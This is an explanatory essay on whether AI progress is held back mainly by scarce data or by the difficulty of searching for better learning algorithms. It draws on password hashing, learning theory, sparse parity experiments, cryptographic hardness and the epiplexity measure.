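# Is AI progress limited by data or by the search for better programs?

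## The question and the two answers

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, and people may lack a better one for either of two reasons. They may have too little information to tell which program is the right one, or they may have enough information but have searched too little among the possibilities. The data view is that AI is held back mainly by data that is too scarce, too poor or too narrow. The search view is that the available information would suffice, and that the hard part is finding the right program. The answer matters because AI companies hope that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves. Such systems might improve quickly inside a data centre if search is the limit, but they would have to wait for experience of the outside world if data is the limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), a news article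 on the dispute, finds the two camps closer than they sound, because both expect that AI still needs new discoveries and they differ mostly on how long those will take.

### Bits, programs and a password

A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one candidate out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so twenty bits can single out one object among $2^{20}$, about a million. A program is a list of instructions that turns an input into an output, and its size can also be measured in bits. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The first million digits of pi have a short description because a few lines of code can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list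 of tosses.

Description length doesn't measure how long the program runs, and password storage shows why that matters. Instead of storing its users' passwords, a website can store a hash of each one, the output of a fixed, public function that turns any text into a string of, say, 256 bits. Computing the hash from the password takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function. Suppose a thief steals a hash and knows that the password has eight characters, chosen at random from the 95 on a keyboard. There are $95^8$ such passwords, about 6.6 million billion, so specifying one takes about 53 bits. The hash has 256 bits, so almost certainly only one of these passwords matches it. The thief then has enough information to determine the password, but no practical way to work out what it is from the hash.

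To recover an eight-character password from its hash, an attacker must try candidates, and trying all of them at a billion per second takes 77 days. A twelve-character password raises the information required from 53 bits to 79, still far less than the hash contains, but the search would take 17 million years. The search program is only a few lines long, because it only has to try every candidate until one matches.

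The thief can also lack data rather than computing power. If the thief recovers only 20 bits of the hash, about six billion eight-character passwords fit equally well, and no amount of computing is enough to identify the right one.

Classical information theory ignores how much computation a search takes. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that by its measure an encrypted message carries a great deal of information about the plans it hides, even if whoever intercepts it can't use it. They propose a measure that counts only what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Under that measure, computation can "create usable information", for instance by decrypting the message. Cryptographers have long distinguished between the information a message contains and what an adversary can extract from it. Claude Shannon,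 who founded information theory, defined perfect secrecy to mean that the coded message reveals nothing even to an adversary with unlimited computing power. The survey *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* presents one of the standard modern definitions of security as the natural extension of his idea to adversaries with limited computing power.

### How training searches

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic that depend on stored numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights gives a different candidate program, and together these programs form the hypothesis space. In *Software 2.0* (2017), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasted this approach with ordinary programming, in which a person writes the program line by line. The designer of a network specifies the behaviour wanted, usually with a dataset of examples, and supplies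 a rough skeleton of the program. The computer then searches for weights that work.

Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* illustrates that search with noughts and crosses. The search starts from a random strategy, changes a handful of its moves, keeps the change if the new strategy beats the old one, and repeats. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is a more efficient version. It uses calculus to work out which way to adjust every weight at once to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

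This works only when a nearly correct guess scores better than a wildly wrong one. It fails for passwords, because a guess with seven of the eight characters right produces a hash that looks as wrong as any other. The password example therefore shows that you can have enough information to determine an answer without having the answer, but it is a poor guide to how large that gap is in machine learning, where small improvements in score can guide the search.

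Data usually fit more than one rule. After 2, 4, 8, the next number may be 16, if the rule is doubling, or 14, if the gaps grow by two each time. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules before it has seen more data. A password thief who tries names and birthdays before random strings has a good inductive bias for passwords that people choose, but it is useless for passwords that a machine generated. A bias that suits the subject raises sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data.

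### Two levels of search

Training is a search for a trained model, the finished set of weights, while research is a search for a learning algorithm, the program that turns data into a trained model. The search for learning algorithms is done mostly by people, who think of a change, train a model with it and keep the change if the result is better than the old one. Each trial requires a whole training run (often a small one), which is one reason research is expensive.

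In the password example, training corresponds to running the guessing program on one hash. Research corresponds to looking for a flaw in the hash function, and whoever found one could open every account that relied on that function. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, rests much of its case on a similar contrast between a network trained on chess, which transfers badly to Go, and a single learning algorithm, which can master both games.

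Much of the disagreement comes from whether people treat the learning algorithm as fixed. Suppose a company has ten thousand examples of a clerical task and its model needs ten million. Two people can both have these facts right and still describe the problem differently. An engineer who must use the existing algorithm will call it a shortage of data, while a researcher who believes a better algorithm could manage with ten thousand examples will call it a failure of search.

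### Three quantities called information

The word "information" also runs together three quantities of very different size.

One quantity is the number of bits that specify the learning algorithm. In February 2026, Karpathy published a script that trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, with no outside code libraries. According to his *microgpt*, the lines cover handling the documents, dividing them into tokens (the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word), the network, the training method and the generation of new text. At forty characters a line, the script is about 64,000 bits long. This figure leaves out the Python language underneath, and *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a commentary on the script, concedes that fitting the core of modern AI into it may be an oversimplification. Karpathy says everything else is just efficiency,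 but that is a large exception for the present question because efficiency determines whether a search finishes. The script's short length also doesn't mean it was easy to find. Karpathy calls it the culmination of a decade of his own attempts at simplification, and the methods it condenses took the field much longer to develop.

The trained model is vastly bigger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. At sixteen bits a weight, that is 80 trillion bits of storage, but the model's description length may be far smaller. Anyone with the learning algorithm, the training data and the random numbers used in training could rerun the training and get the same weights, so the description length cannot be much more than the combined length of those three.

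The third quantity is the number of bits in the training data. Patel puts the training data for leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At about four characters a token, even 10 trillion tokens are 320 trillion bits of plain text. Most of those bits are irrelevant to any one task, and even a large dataset can contain almost nothing about the task of interest. Arguments from the small size of the human genome depend on which of these three quantities the genome is compared with.

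### The case for each view

The data view is strongest for tasks that leave no record. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the relevant data does not exist for most work of economic interest. According to Reed, the internet holds plenty of description and advice about such work but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Computer code is the great exception, because the text is the work itself. Training on the rest is like trying to produce a chess champion from chess commentary without the games. Greater sample efficiency would not help, because the samples are missing. More tentatively, Reed suggests that some information comes into being only when a product reaches its market, and that no simulation can supply preferences that buyers have not yet revealed.

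Others base the data view on the history of the field. Jack Morris, in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025), ties each major breakthrough to a new source of data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress to better datasets. Before today's chatbots existed, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that cultivating good datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold compared with work on algorithms alone.

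Holders of the search view cite human learning as evidence. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, a tiny fraction of what a leading model is trained on. A teenager learns to drive with some 20 hours of practice. On this view, brains seem to run a learning algorithm that needs far less data, and AI lacks such a program. Forethought expects that automated researchers could find a comparable algorithm inside a data centre. A system using it could then learn each job from about as much experience as a human trainee needs, even if that experience were just as messy. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, takes the same position in Transformer.

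Both sides agree that a system needs some experience of every task, but they disagree about how much. Reed responds that to tell whether one learning algorithm is better than another, researchers have to try both on a varied set of real problems, which a data centre cut off from the economy may not have. If he is right, the search for a learning algorithm can itself run short of data. The shortage would be less serious if success on the problems a laboratory does have, such as coding, mathematics and games, reliably predicted success on others.

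Patel partly agrees with both answers. He thinks recent models have improved mainly because companies trained them on more and better data, but he also thinks people learn in some fundamentally more efficient way. These beliefs are consistent, since the first is about what existing algorithms need and the second implies that a better algorithm exists.

### What would tell them apart

A rising test score is compatible with either view. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explained why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wrote that developers can achieve skill at a known task in two ways, by building in unlimited prior knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. His example of built-in knowledge is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. His extreme example of the use of data is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a vast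 number of situations and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar entry. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything else. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play, yet ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

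Chollet therefore separates skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the new task. He also judged that the deep networks of 2019 closely resembled lookup tables. Even if that judgement is wrong about those networks or later ones, a score alone does not show how much a system relied on prior knowledge and experience to achieve it.

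A better test compares the gain from new data with search held fixed to the gain from more search with data held fixed. For language models, Millidge proposes fixing the amount of computation and training models with the network design and training recipe of 2022 and with those of 2025, each on data from both years. The results would show whether changing the data or changing the design and recipe brings the larger gain. *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind.

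In this test, "more search" may mean a longer training run or more research on the learning algorithm, and these can give opposite answers. "New data" may mean more of the same data, better examples of the same skills, or examples of skills that were missing. Search and data also overlap, because developers now use trained models to pick out the most useful web pages, so an improved dataset is partly a product of search. Any result applies only to the methods and data the experimenters started with.

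Both limits can bind at once, and sometimes one can stand in for the other. If someone tells the thief the first four characters of the eight-character password, his search shrinks from 77 days to less than a tenth of a second, although the hint contains nothing that the hash had not already settled. Data of the right kind has saved him the search. In machine learning the exchange can also run the other way, though within limits. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to several hundred training runs, gives a language model's prediction error as

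$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. Because the terms simply add, a bigger network can remove the middle term and do nothing about the last. In a run that divides its computation well between size and data, the middle term is about four fifths as large as the last, so an infinitely large network could let the last term grow by a factor of 1.8 and still predict equally well. That works out at between eight and nine times less data; *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds it to ten. The ceiling applies to one family of networks under one training method, and the gap between models and people is thousands of times wider than that, which is why Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve.

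## What learning theory says about examples and search

Scaling laws such as Chinchilla's describe particular networks under a particular training method. Learning theory, a branch of mathematics, covers what any learner could do with a given set of examples. It separates the number of examples a learner needs from the computation it takes to use them.

### How many examples single out a rule

Suppose a learner has a finite set $H$ of candidate programs, each of which answers yes or no to any input. It sees $m$ random examples with the correct answers and picks a candidate that agrees with all of them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives a short proof from the 1980s of how well that candidate will do on new inputs from the same source.

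Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. That chance is no more than $\delta$ if

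$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

This is the Occam bound, named after the maxim to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that a bad one will fit the examples by luck. If every candidate has a description of $\ell$ bits, then $\ln|H|$ is at most $0.69\,\ell$, and the number of examples needed grows linearly with the description length. The number of possible candidates, however, doubles with every extra bit. With a million candidates (20 bits), about 2,100 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, and with a trillion candidates (40 bits), about 3,500 are.

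The proof assumes that the learner can find a candidate that agrees with all the examples. If the only way to find one is to try them all, a million times as many candidates require a million times as much work, but only 1,400 more examples.

### Ten switches out of a hundred

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard test problem as a light bulb controlled by a few of many switches. Say there are 100 switches and ten of them work. Flipping any one of the ten turns the bulb on or off, so whether it is lit depends on whether an odd or even number of those ten are on. The learner sees random settings of all 100 switches, along with whether the bulb is lit for each setting, and has to work out which ten matter. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a sparse parity.

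There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to choose ten switches out of 100, so naming the right ten takes 44 bits. Any wrong choice predicts the bulb correctly in exactly half of all settings, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 54 examples, only about 0.001 wrong choices remain on average, so the examples almost certainly identify the right ten.

Finding that answer is harder because a choice with nine of the ten switches right predicts the bulb no better than a coin toss, so a search can't tell when it is close. Blind search may have to try all 17 trillion choices, which takes nearly five hours at a billion per second. If 20 switches out of 200 work instead, about 100 examples still determine the answer, but trying every choice at the same speed would take 51 billion years.

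A program can search faster without more data. Every set of ten switches splits into two sets of five, and there are only 75 million sets of five. The program can list each five-switch set's predictions for the 54 examples, then sort the lists to quickly find two that combine to give the observed results.

With slightly more than 100 examples, there is a much faster method. It treats each switch as an unknown that equals 1 if the switch works and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives an equation stating whether the sum of the unknowns for the switches that are on is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves a hundred such equations in about a million elementary steps, which takes roughly a millisecond. It needs more than the minimum of 54 examples because it does not use the fact that only ten switches work, so it has to choose among all $2^{100}$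 sets of switches. It can search this much larger set quickly because the set has a convenient structure. Someone who knew only blind search would gain nothing from the extra examples.

Suppose that a quarter of the labels are wrong. About 540 examples still single out the right ten switches with 99.9% confidence, because the right choice matches roughly 75% of the labels and any wrong one roughly 50%. But elimination works by adding equations together, which compounds the errors until the results are no better than coin tosses. The chance that 100 examples all have correct labels is about one in three trillion. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports the general belief that with noisy labels every method needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as $n^{ck}$, for $n$ switches of which $k$ work and some constant $c$. Nobody has proved this,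 but several encryption schemes rely on it. So noise raises the number of examples needed tenfold here, but it raises the number of steps from a million to something like the number in the original search.

### Searching through all programs

Someone had to notice that the bulb problem is a set of equations. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure that needs no such insight, as long as there is a quick way to check a proposed answer. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the computing time. If some program of $\ell$ bits produces a correct answer in $t$ steps, the procedure finds an answer within about

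$$2^{\ell}\times t$$

steps. Goldberg and colleagues give the related definition of Levin complexity, which is the smallest value of $\ell + \log_2 t$ over all programs that produce a given object. That sum is the logarithm of the search cost. Unlike ordinary description length, it therefore counts a slow program as more complex than a fast one of the same size.

Levin's search is optimal in a limited sense, since no other method beats it by more than a constant factor. But that factor is $2^\ell$, which has more than 19,000 digits for Karpathy's 64,000-bit script. Compressing the script a hundredfold would still leave a factor with 193 digits, and the brain's specification is usually estimated to be longer than the script.

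A small description length is therefore poor evidence that a program is easy to find or that it is out of reach. The search takes $2^\ell$ attempts if the searcher learns nothing from failures, but researchers do learn from theirs. How much this shortens the search depends on how often a partial improvement leads to a better score, which can't be determined from the program's length.

### Buying speed with data

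Adding examples to make elimination possible is one case of a more general method. *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) explains the method as replacing a small set of candidates that is hard to search with a larger set that is easy to search. The larger set requires more examples because more candidates could fit the examples by luck.

Rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold, illustrate a possible trade-off between data and computation. If the inputs have $d$ yes-or-no features, around $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to determine such a rule with error rate $\varepsilon$. Most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can find a rule of this form that fits the examples. But the rule can be rewritten as a single, longer list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this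 or that or the other". There are roughly $d^3$ possible conditions, and a fast algorithm can find a list that fits, but it needs around $d^3/\varepsilon$ examples. For 100 features that is 10,000 times as much data, leaving constant factors aside. The example is suggestive but incomplete, because nobody has shown that a fast method must use so many examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for a problem they designed, a learner with few examples needs much more computation than a learner with many. The proof assumes that some scrambling functions are easy to apply but hard to reverse. Each example contains a scrambled copy of a secret string of $n$ bits and a random selection of positions in the string. The label says whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. No two secrets have the same scrambled copy, so a single example contains enough information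 to determine the secret. But a learner with a handful of examples can do well only by unscrambling the secret, which takes about $2^n$ steps by exhaustive search. With a number of examples proportional to $n$, the learner can predict labels without the secret, because almost any new selection of positions is a combination of earlier selections, and combining the earlier labels in the same way gives the answer.

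The first example already determines the answer, but the additional examples, like the hint about the password, make an impossible computation easy. A shortage of data can therefore look like a shortage of search, and vice versa. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that their problem is synthetic. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) studies a more ordinary kind of rule, a weighted vote over features that are nearly all zero.

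### What gradient descent does with parities

AI companies train their models by gradient descent, which cannot use the elimination trick. It works only with averages over many examples, and averaging hides the equation that each example supplies. Barak and colleagues note that about $k\log n$ examples are enough to determine a sparse parity, but that any method working from noisy averages needs on the order of $n^k$ examples.

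They then tested how close real training comes to that limit. They trained 15 network configurations on problems with 10 to 30 switches, of which two to four worked, and supplied fresh examples at every step. With a suitable step size, every configuration found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its attempts. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the theoretical limit. For most of the training, the networks predicted no better than chance, then their error dropped suddenly.

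Barak and colleagues found evidence that this pattern comes from gradual learning rather than blind guessing followed by a lucky hit. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as some would have if they were guessing blindly. Inside the networks, the weights on the working switches changed slightly more at each step than the others, and this difference built up long before it affected the error. So gradient descent can make steady progress even when the score doesn't show it. Their problems were small, though, and on larger ones the number of steps grew faster.

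Edelman and colleagues looked at what happens when the examples are limited. They proved a bound that links four resources. Leaving out logarithmic factors, gradient descent with slightly inexact gradients can learn every sparse parity only if

$$\text{weights}\times\text{steps}\times\text{examples} \;\gtrsim\; \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}\times\text{chance of success}$$

For ten switches out of 100 and near-certain success, the right-hand side is about 9 trillion. A network with a million weights, trained for 1,000 steps, would need at least about 9,000 examples. With ten times as many weights, that minimum would fall to about 900. Satisfying the bound does not guarantee success, but the bound shows that data and computation can substitute for each other over a wide range.

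Edelman and colleagues confirmed the exchange in about 200,000 training runs, using networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Larger networks succeeded with smaller datasets. Each neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to start with weights from which training can find the working switches with little data. A larger network contains more of these neurons, so its size acts as a parallel search. Barak and colleagues had found that extra neurons soon stopped helping, but they gave their networks an unlimited supply of new examples, so the starting weights mattered less.

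In some of the smaller networks, more data made success rarer or slower. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) likewise reports that repeating a smaller dataset can speed up learning, and attributes this to biases that arise by chance in small samples. A learner can in principle always ignore surplus data, but a fixed training method has no way to select which data to ignore.

### Rules that no efficient learner can learn

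For some rules, neither insight nor extra data seems to help. Cryptographers build functions that use a secret key, say 128 random bits, to turn any input into an output that looks random. The function is quick to compute with the key, but without it no efficient test can distinguish the outputs from random bits. The whole rule is a short program plus 128 bits, so by the same arithmetic as for the light bulb, 138 examples with one-bit outputs almost certainly determine the key. Epiplexity, a recent measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, also starts from this gap between a short description and data that look random.

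Goldberg and colleagues explain why an efficient learner for all short, fast programs would break this cryptography. Suppose you had such a learner and a box containing either a keyed function or a truly random one. You could give the learner examples from the box and have it predict the outputs for new inputs. If the function is random, the learner will be right half the time, because the earlier outputs reveal nothing about the new ones. If the function is keyed, the learner will do better, because a keyed function is a short, fast program. You could therefore use the learner's score to identify which kind of function is in the box, which keyed functions are designed to prevent.

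The conclusion holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than a coin toss for typical keys and can choose which inputs to ask about. No feasible amount of further data would help it.

If today's cryptography is secure, researchers will never find a learning algorithm that works efficiently on every rule with a short description. Any efficient learner must have an inductive bias that suits some rules and fails on others. This barely weakens Forethought's version of the search view, because Forethought expects to find an algorithm about as good as the brain's, and people can't learn a cipher from examples either. It does rule out the stronger claim that a good enough learner could always learn from the minimum amount of data.

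Mathematicians have not proved whether cryptography is secure. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are all consistent with what they have proved. The worlds differ in how hard it is to find solutions that are easy to check, and in whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| World | What is hard | Consequence for learning short, fast programs |
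|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Finding a solution is about as easy as checking it | Learners can quickly find a short program that fits, so data is the main limit |
| Heuristica | Some problems are hard, but typical cases are easy | Efficient general learning is possible |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but there are no one-way functions | Learners can do better than chance on typical rules |
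| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | No efficient general learner exists |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is also secure | No efficient general learner exists |

Online banking and shopping depend on public-key encryption, and so on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania. If we do, search limits the learning of at least some rules, however much data there is. A practical algorithm showing that we live in Algorithmica instead would nearly settle the dispute in favor of the data view, because computers could then find the best short program for any dataset. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the success of machine learning is not evidence that we live in Algorithmica. Practical systems are not known to learn arbitrary programs or break standard encryption.

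### Seeing the steps

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) studies what changes when a learner sees how each answer was computed, instead of only the input and the answer. It builds on a framework that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A learner receives examples one after another, guesses a program after each, and succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct one, however long that takes. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn every computable function in this way from inputs and outputs alone. For any learner, there is some computable function for which it never settles on a correct program.

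Papazov and Flammarion show that a rough limit on running time is enough to remove the obstacle. A learner that knows roughly how long the true program takes can discard any candidate that runs for much longer. Without that limit, it might wait forever for an answer. It can then try the remaining candidates from smallest to largest until one fits. This search works in principle, but it may not be practical because the number of candidates grows faster than exponentially with their size.

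Letting the learner observe the steps of a computation changes the problem more deeply. Papazov and Flammarion compare the learner to a student watching a teacher solve an equation. The student sees which symbols the teacher looks at, what she writes and where she turns next, but not what she is thinking. A similar record of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, shows everything except the machine's internal state. The learner has to work out a device with a limited number of internal states from what the device read and did at each step. Such a device is a much simpler kind of object than a whole computation, which the learner would have to guess if it saw only the result.

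The light bulb shows how large the gain can be. Suppose each example comes with a running tally that records, after each switch from left to right, whether the number of working switches turned on so far is odd or even. When a switch is on, the tally changes at that switch if it works and stays the same if it doesn't. After 17 random examples, each of the 100 switches has almost certainly been on at least once, so the learner can tell which ones work. It answers 100 separate yes-or-no questions instead of searching among 17 trillion choices. Noise is no longer a serious problem either. If a quarter of the tally entries are wrong, the learner can collect more examples and settle each switch by majority vote.

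Papazov and Flammarion cite a related 2024 result by Eran Malach, who showed that a very simple kind of language model can learn any computable function on inputs of a fixed length when trained on worked solutions. Papazov and Flammarion also prove a limit on their own approach. The data needed to identify a program can exceed any fixed power of the program's size, even when the learner sees every step.

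These results support the version of the data view in which the problem is poor data. In theory, the step-by-step records that Reed finds missing from the internet can help a learner far more than additional examples of finished work. A defender of the search view can reply that a better learner might compute the missing steps for itself. Gaussian elimination does this in a millisecond for the light bulb without noise, but nobody knows how to do it quickly when there is noise.

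### How far the theorems apply to real AI

Most of these results concern the worst case. A theorem that no efficient learner can handle every rule doesn't show how hard it is to learn the rules of grammar, driving or bookkeeping. Parity is about as hard for gradient descent as a learning problem of its size can be, because a partly correct answer scores no better than a wrong one. In language, by contrast, a model that has learned only which words are common predicts better than chance, and it improves further when it learns which words tend to follow others.

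There is some evidence that the findings about parity carry over to real tasks. In experiments they call preliminary, Edelman and colleagues tried their methods on 16 real classification tasks with data in tables, cutting some of the datasets to a small fraction of their original size. Larger networks nearly always did better, and some outperformed random forests, a standard method for such data. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks in language or programming contain parity-like parts, where no partial answer earns any credit. The more common such parts are, the more the theory supports the search view.

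The Occam bound has the opposite weakness, because the number of examples it gives is always enough but often far more than needed. Counting candidates suggests that larger networks should need more data, but in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues they needed less. The number of examples needed depends on which candidates the training method tends to reach, and a simple count ignores that. The bound also covers only new inputs from the same source as the examples, so it gives no assurance about tasks missing from the training data, which are the data view's main concern.

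The same mathematics applies to researchers who choose a learning algorithm by testing it on tasks. If they were choosing from all scripts as long as Karpathy's, and wanted 99.9% confidence that their choice would fail on at most a tenth of new tasks, the bound would require about 440,000 test tasks. That would support Reed's worry that such a search needs a large supply of real problems. But researchers use their knowledge of the field to narrow the choice. If they narrow it to a million promising designs, and one of these succeeds on every test, about 200 tasks are enough, provided they are a fair sample of the jobs the algorithm will later have to learn.

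## Whether computation can supply information that the data lacks

A program can make its own training examples, whereas learning theory takes the examples as given. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi without seeing any human games. It started with the rules, a short learning algorithm and a network with random weights, and it played against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, using the network to evaluate positions. Training then adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would select and who would win the game. The improved network made later searches better, and repeating this cycle led to superhuman play.

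Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that AlphaZero is a puzzle for the usual measures of information. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are short, and rerunning them with the same random seed would reproduce the trained network, so the network's description length is small. Yet the network takes megabytes to store and reflects knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces that nobody supplied. Description length must therefore be the wrong measure of what AlphaZero learned, because by that measure it learned almost nothing.

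### Why processing seems to add nothing

The data-processing inequality turns the puzzle into a general argument. Let $M$ be an unknown fact about the world, $D$ the available data and $Y$ the output of any program that sees only $D$. Then

$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;D)$$

where $I(M;D)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $M$.

Suppose someone tosses a coin in another room, and a witness who is right three times in four tells you the result. The report carries 0.19 bits of information about the result. Translating the report, rephrasing it a thousand times or training a network on the rephrasings will not add to that. A second witness who is just as reliable and makes independent mistakes would raise the total to 0.33 bits.

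Synthetic data, which a program or a model generates, is much like the rephrasings. Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection of text and has it write a million pages of exercises. The random numbers that vary the exercises also come from a program, so the whole process is a fixed computation on the original text. By the inequality, the exercises contain no information about the world that the text lacked. Even so, Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which synthetic data made models more capable.

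The inequality is a theorem, so no experiment with synthetic data could refute it. But it compares $Y$ with everything $D$ implies, including what no learner has time to work out. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates this with a list that has a mark at one unknown position. A list of 1,024 positions contains all ten bits needed to locate the mark. A learner with time to inspect only half of the list gets 5.5 bits on average. Inspecting the other half supplies the remaining 4.5, although the list has not changed.

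### Structure and noise for a limited learner

Finzi and colleagues propose to measure information relative to a learner with a fixed amount of computing time. Imagine that you want to send someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. You could send a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections wherever its predictions fall short. The best program is

$$P^{*}=\underset{P\text{ runs within time }T}{\arg\min}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

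where $X$ is the dataset, $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average length of the corrections. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that this learner can extract from it. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner.

A million coin tosses have a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that always gives 50%. A million alternating zeros and ones have almost no entropy or epiplexity. A cryptographic generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million random-looking bits. Its output has a tiny description length, but to a learner with limited time it has about a million bits of entropy and still almost no epiplexity. Computation has therefore created a lot of information in the sense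 of entropy for that learner, but none worth learning.

Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information limits only the time a model takes to make predictions, so the best model could require too much computation to find. Epiplexity sets a single limit on training and prediction combined, and it separates structure from noise.

Finzi and colleagues can prove little about how much structure data contains. Assuming one-way functions exist, they show that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Growth at that rate is far too slow to account for what models seem to learn from text, so the case for large amounts of learnable structure depends on measurement.

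Nobody can search through all programs, so epiplexity is estimated by training neural networks. A language model's loss is the number of bits per token needed to correct its predictions. The simpler of the two estimates adds up, for each training token, the difference between the loss at that point and the finished model's loss on the same data. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the area is half a billion bits, or about 60 megabytes. Random data gives almost no area because the loss never falls, and so does very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

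This estimate isn't a strict bound on the length of any program. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to steer the student, but this method is typically two to ten times slower. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, although the two rank datasets in much the same order. Both depend on the network and the training method, so a better learning algorithm could change the estimates for the same data.

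### Learning more than the rule that made the data

Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so specifying one takes eight bits. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of this data.

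| Rule | What training looked like | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling as computation increased | Medium | High |

The three programs that generated the data were almost identical and took the same amount of computation to run, but only one produced data with much to learn from. More computation therefore doesn't necessarily produce more useful data.

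Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model with too little computation to work through 48 steps can still predict much of the result by learning to recognise these patterns and what happens when they meet. That takes a longer program than the rule itself. To test this explanation, Finzi and colleagues trained other models to write out the intermediate states one after another. With little computation these models did worse, but above a certain amount they suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule step by step. The first models had gained real knowledge of the patterns, which substituted for the computation they lacked. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is similar, since a player who could calculate every line to the end would not need opening theory.

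Another experiment shows a limit to how much computation can help. The models had to predict the state of a 32-cell row after four steps of rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tried every possible combination and discarded those that didn't fit the part of the answer it had already seen. Training eventually reduced the loss to one bit per hidden cell but could not reduce it further, because the visible cells contained no information about the hidden ones.

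Finzi and colleagues compare such tasks to a murder mystery, an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but to predict the name before the detective reveals it, a model has to solve the case. A model trained only to predict human text may therefore need skills that the writers did not use. This weakens the claim that imitating people can never take a model beyond them, although it doesn't show how far beyond them a model will get.

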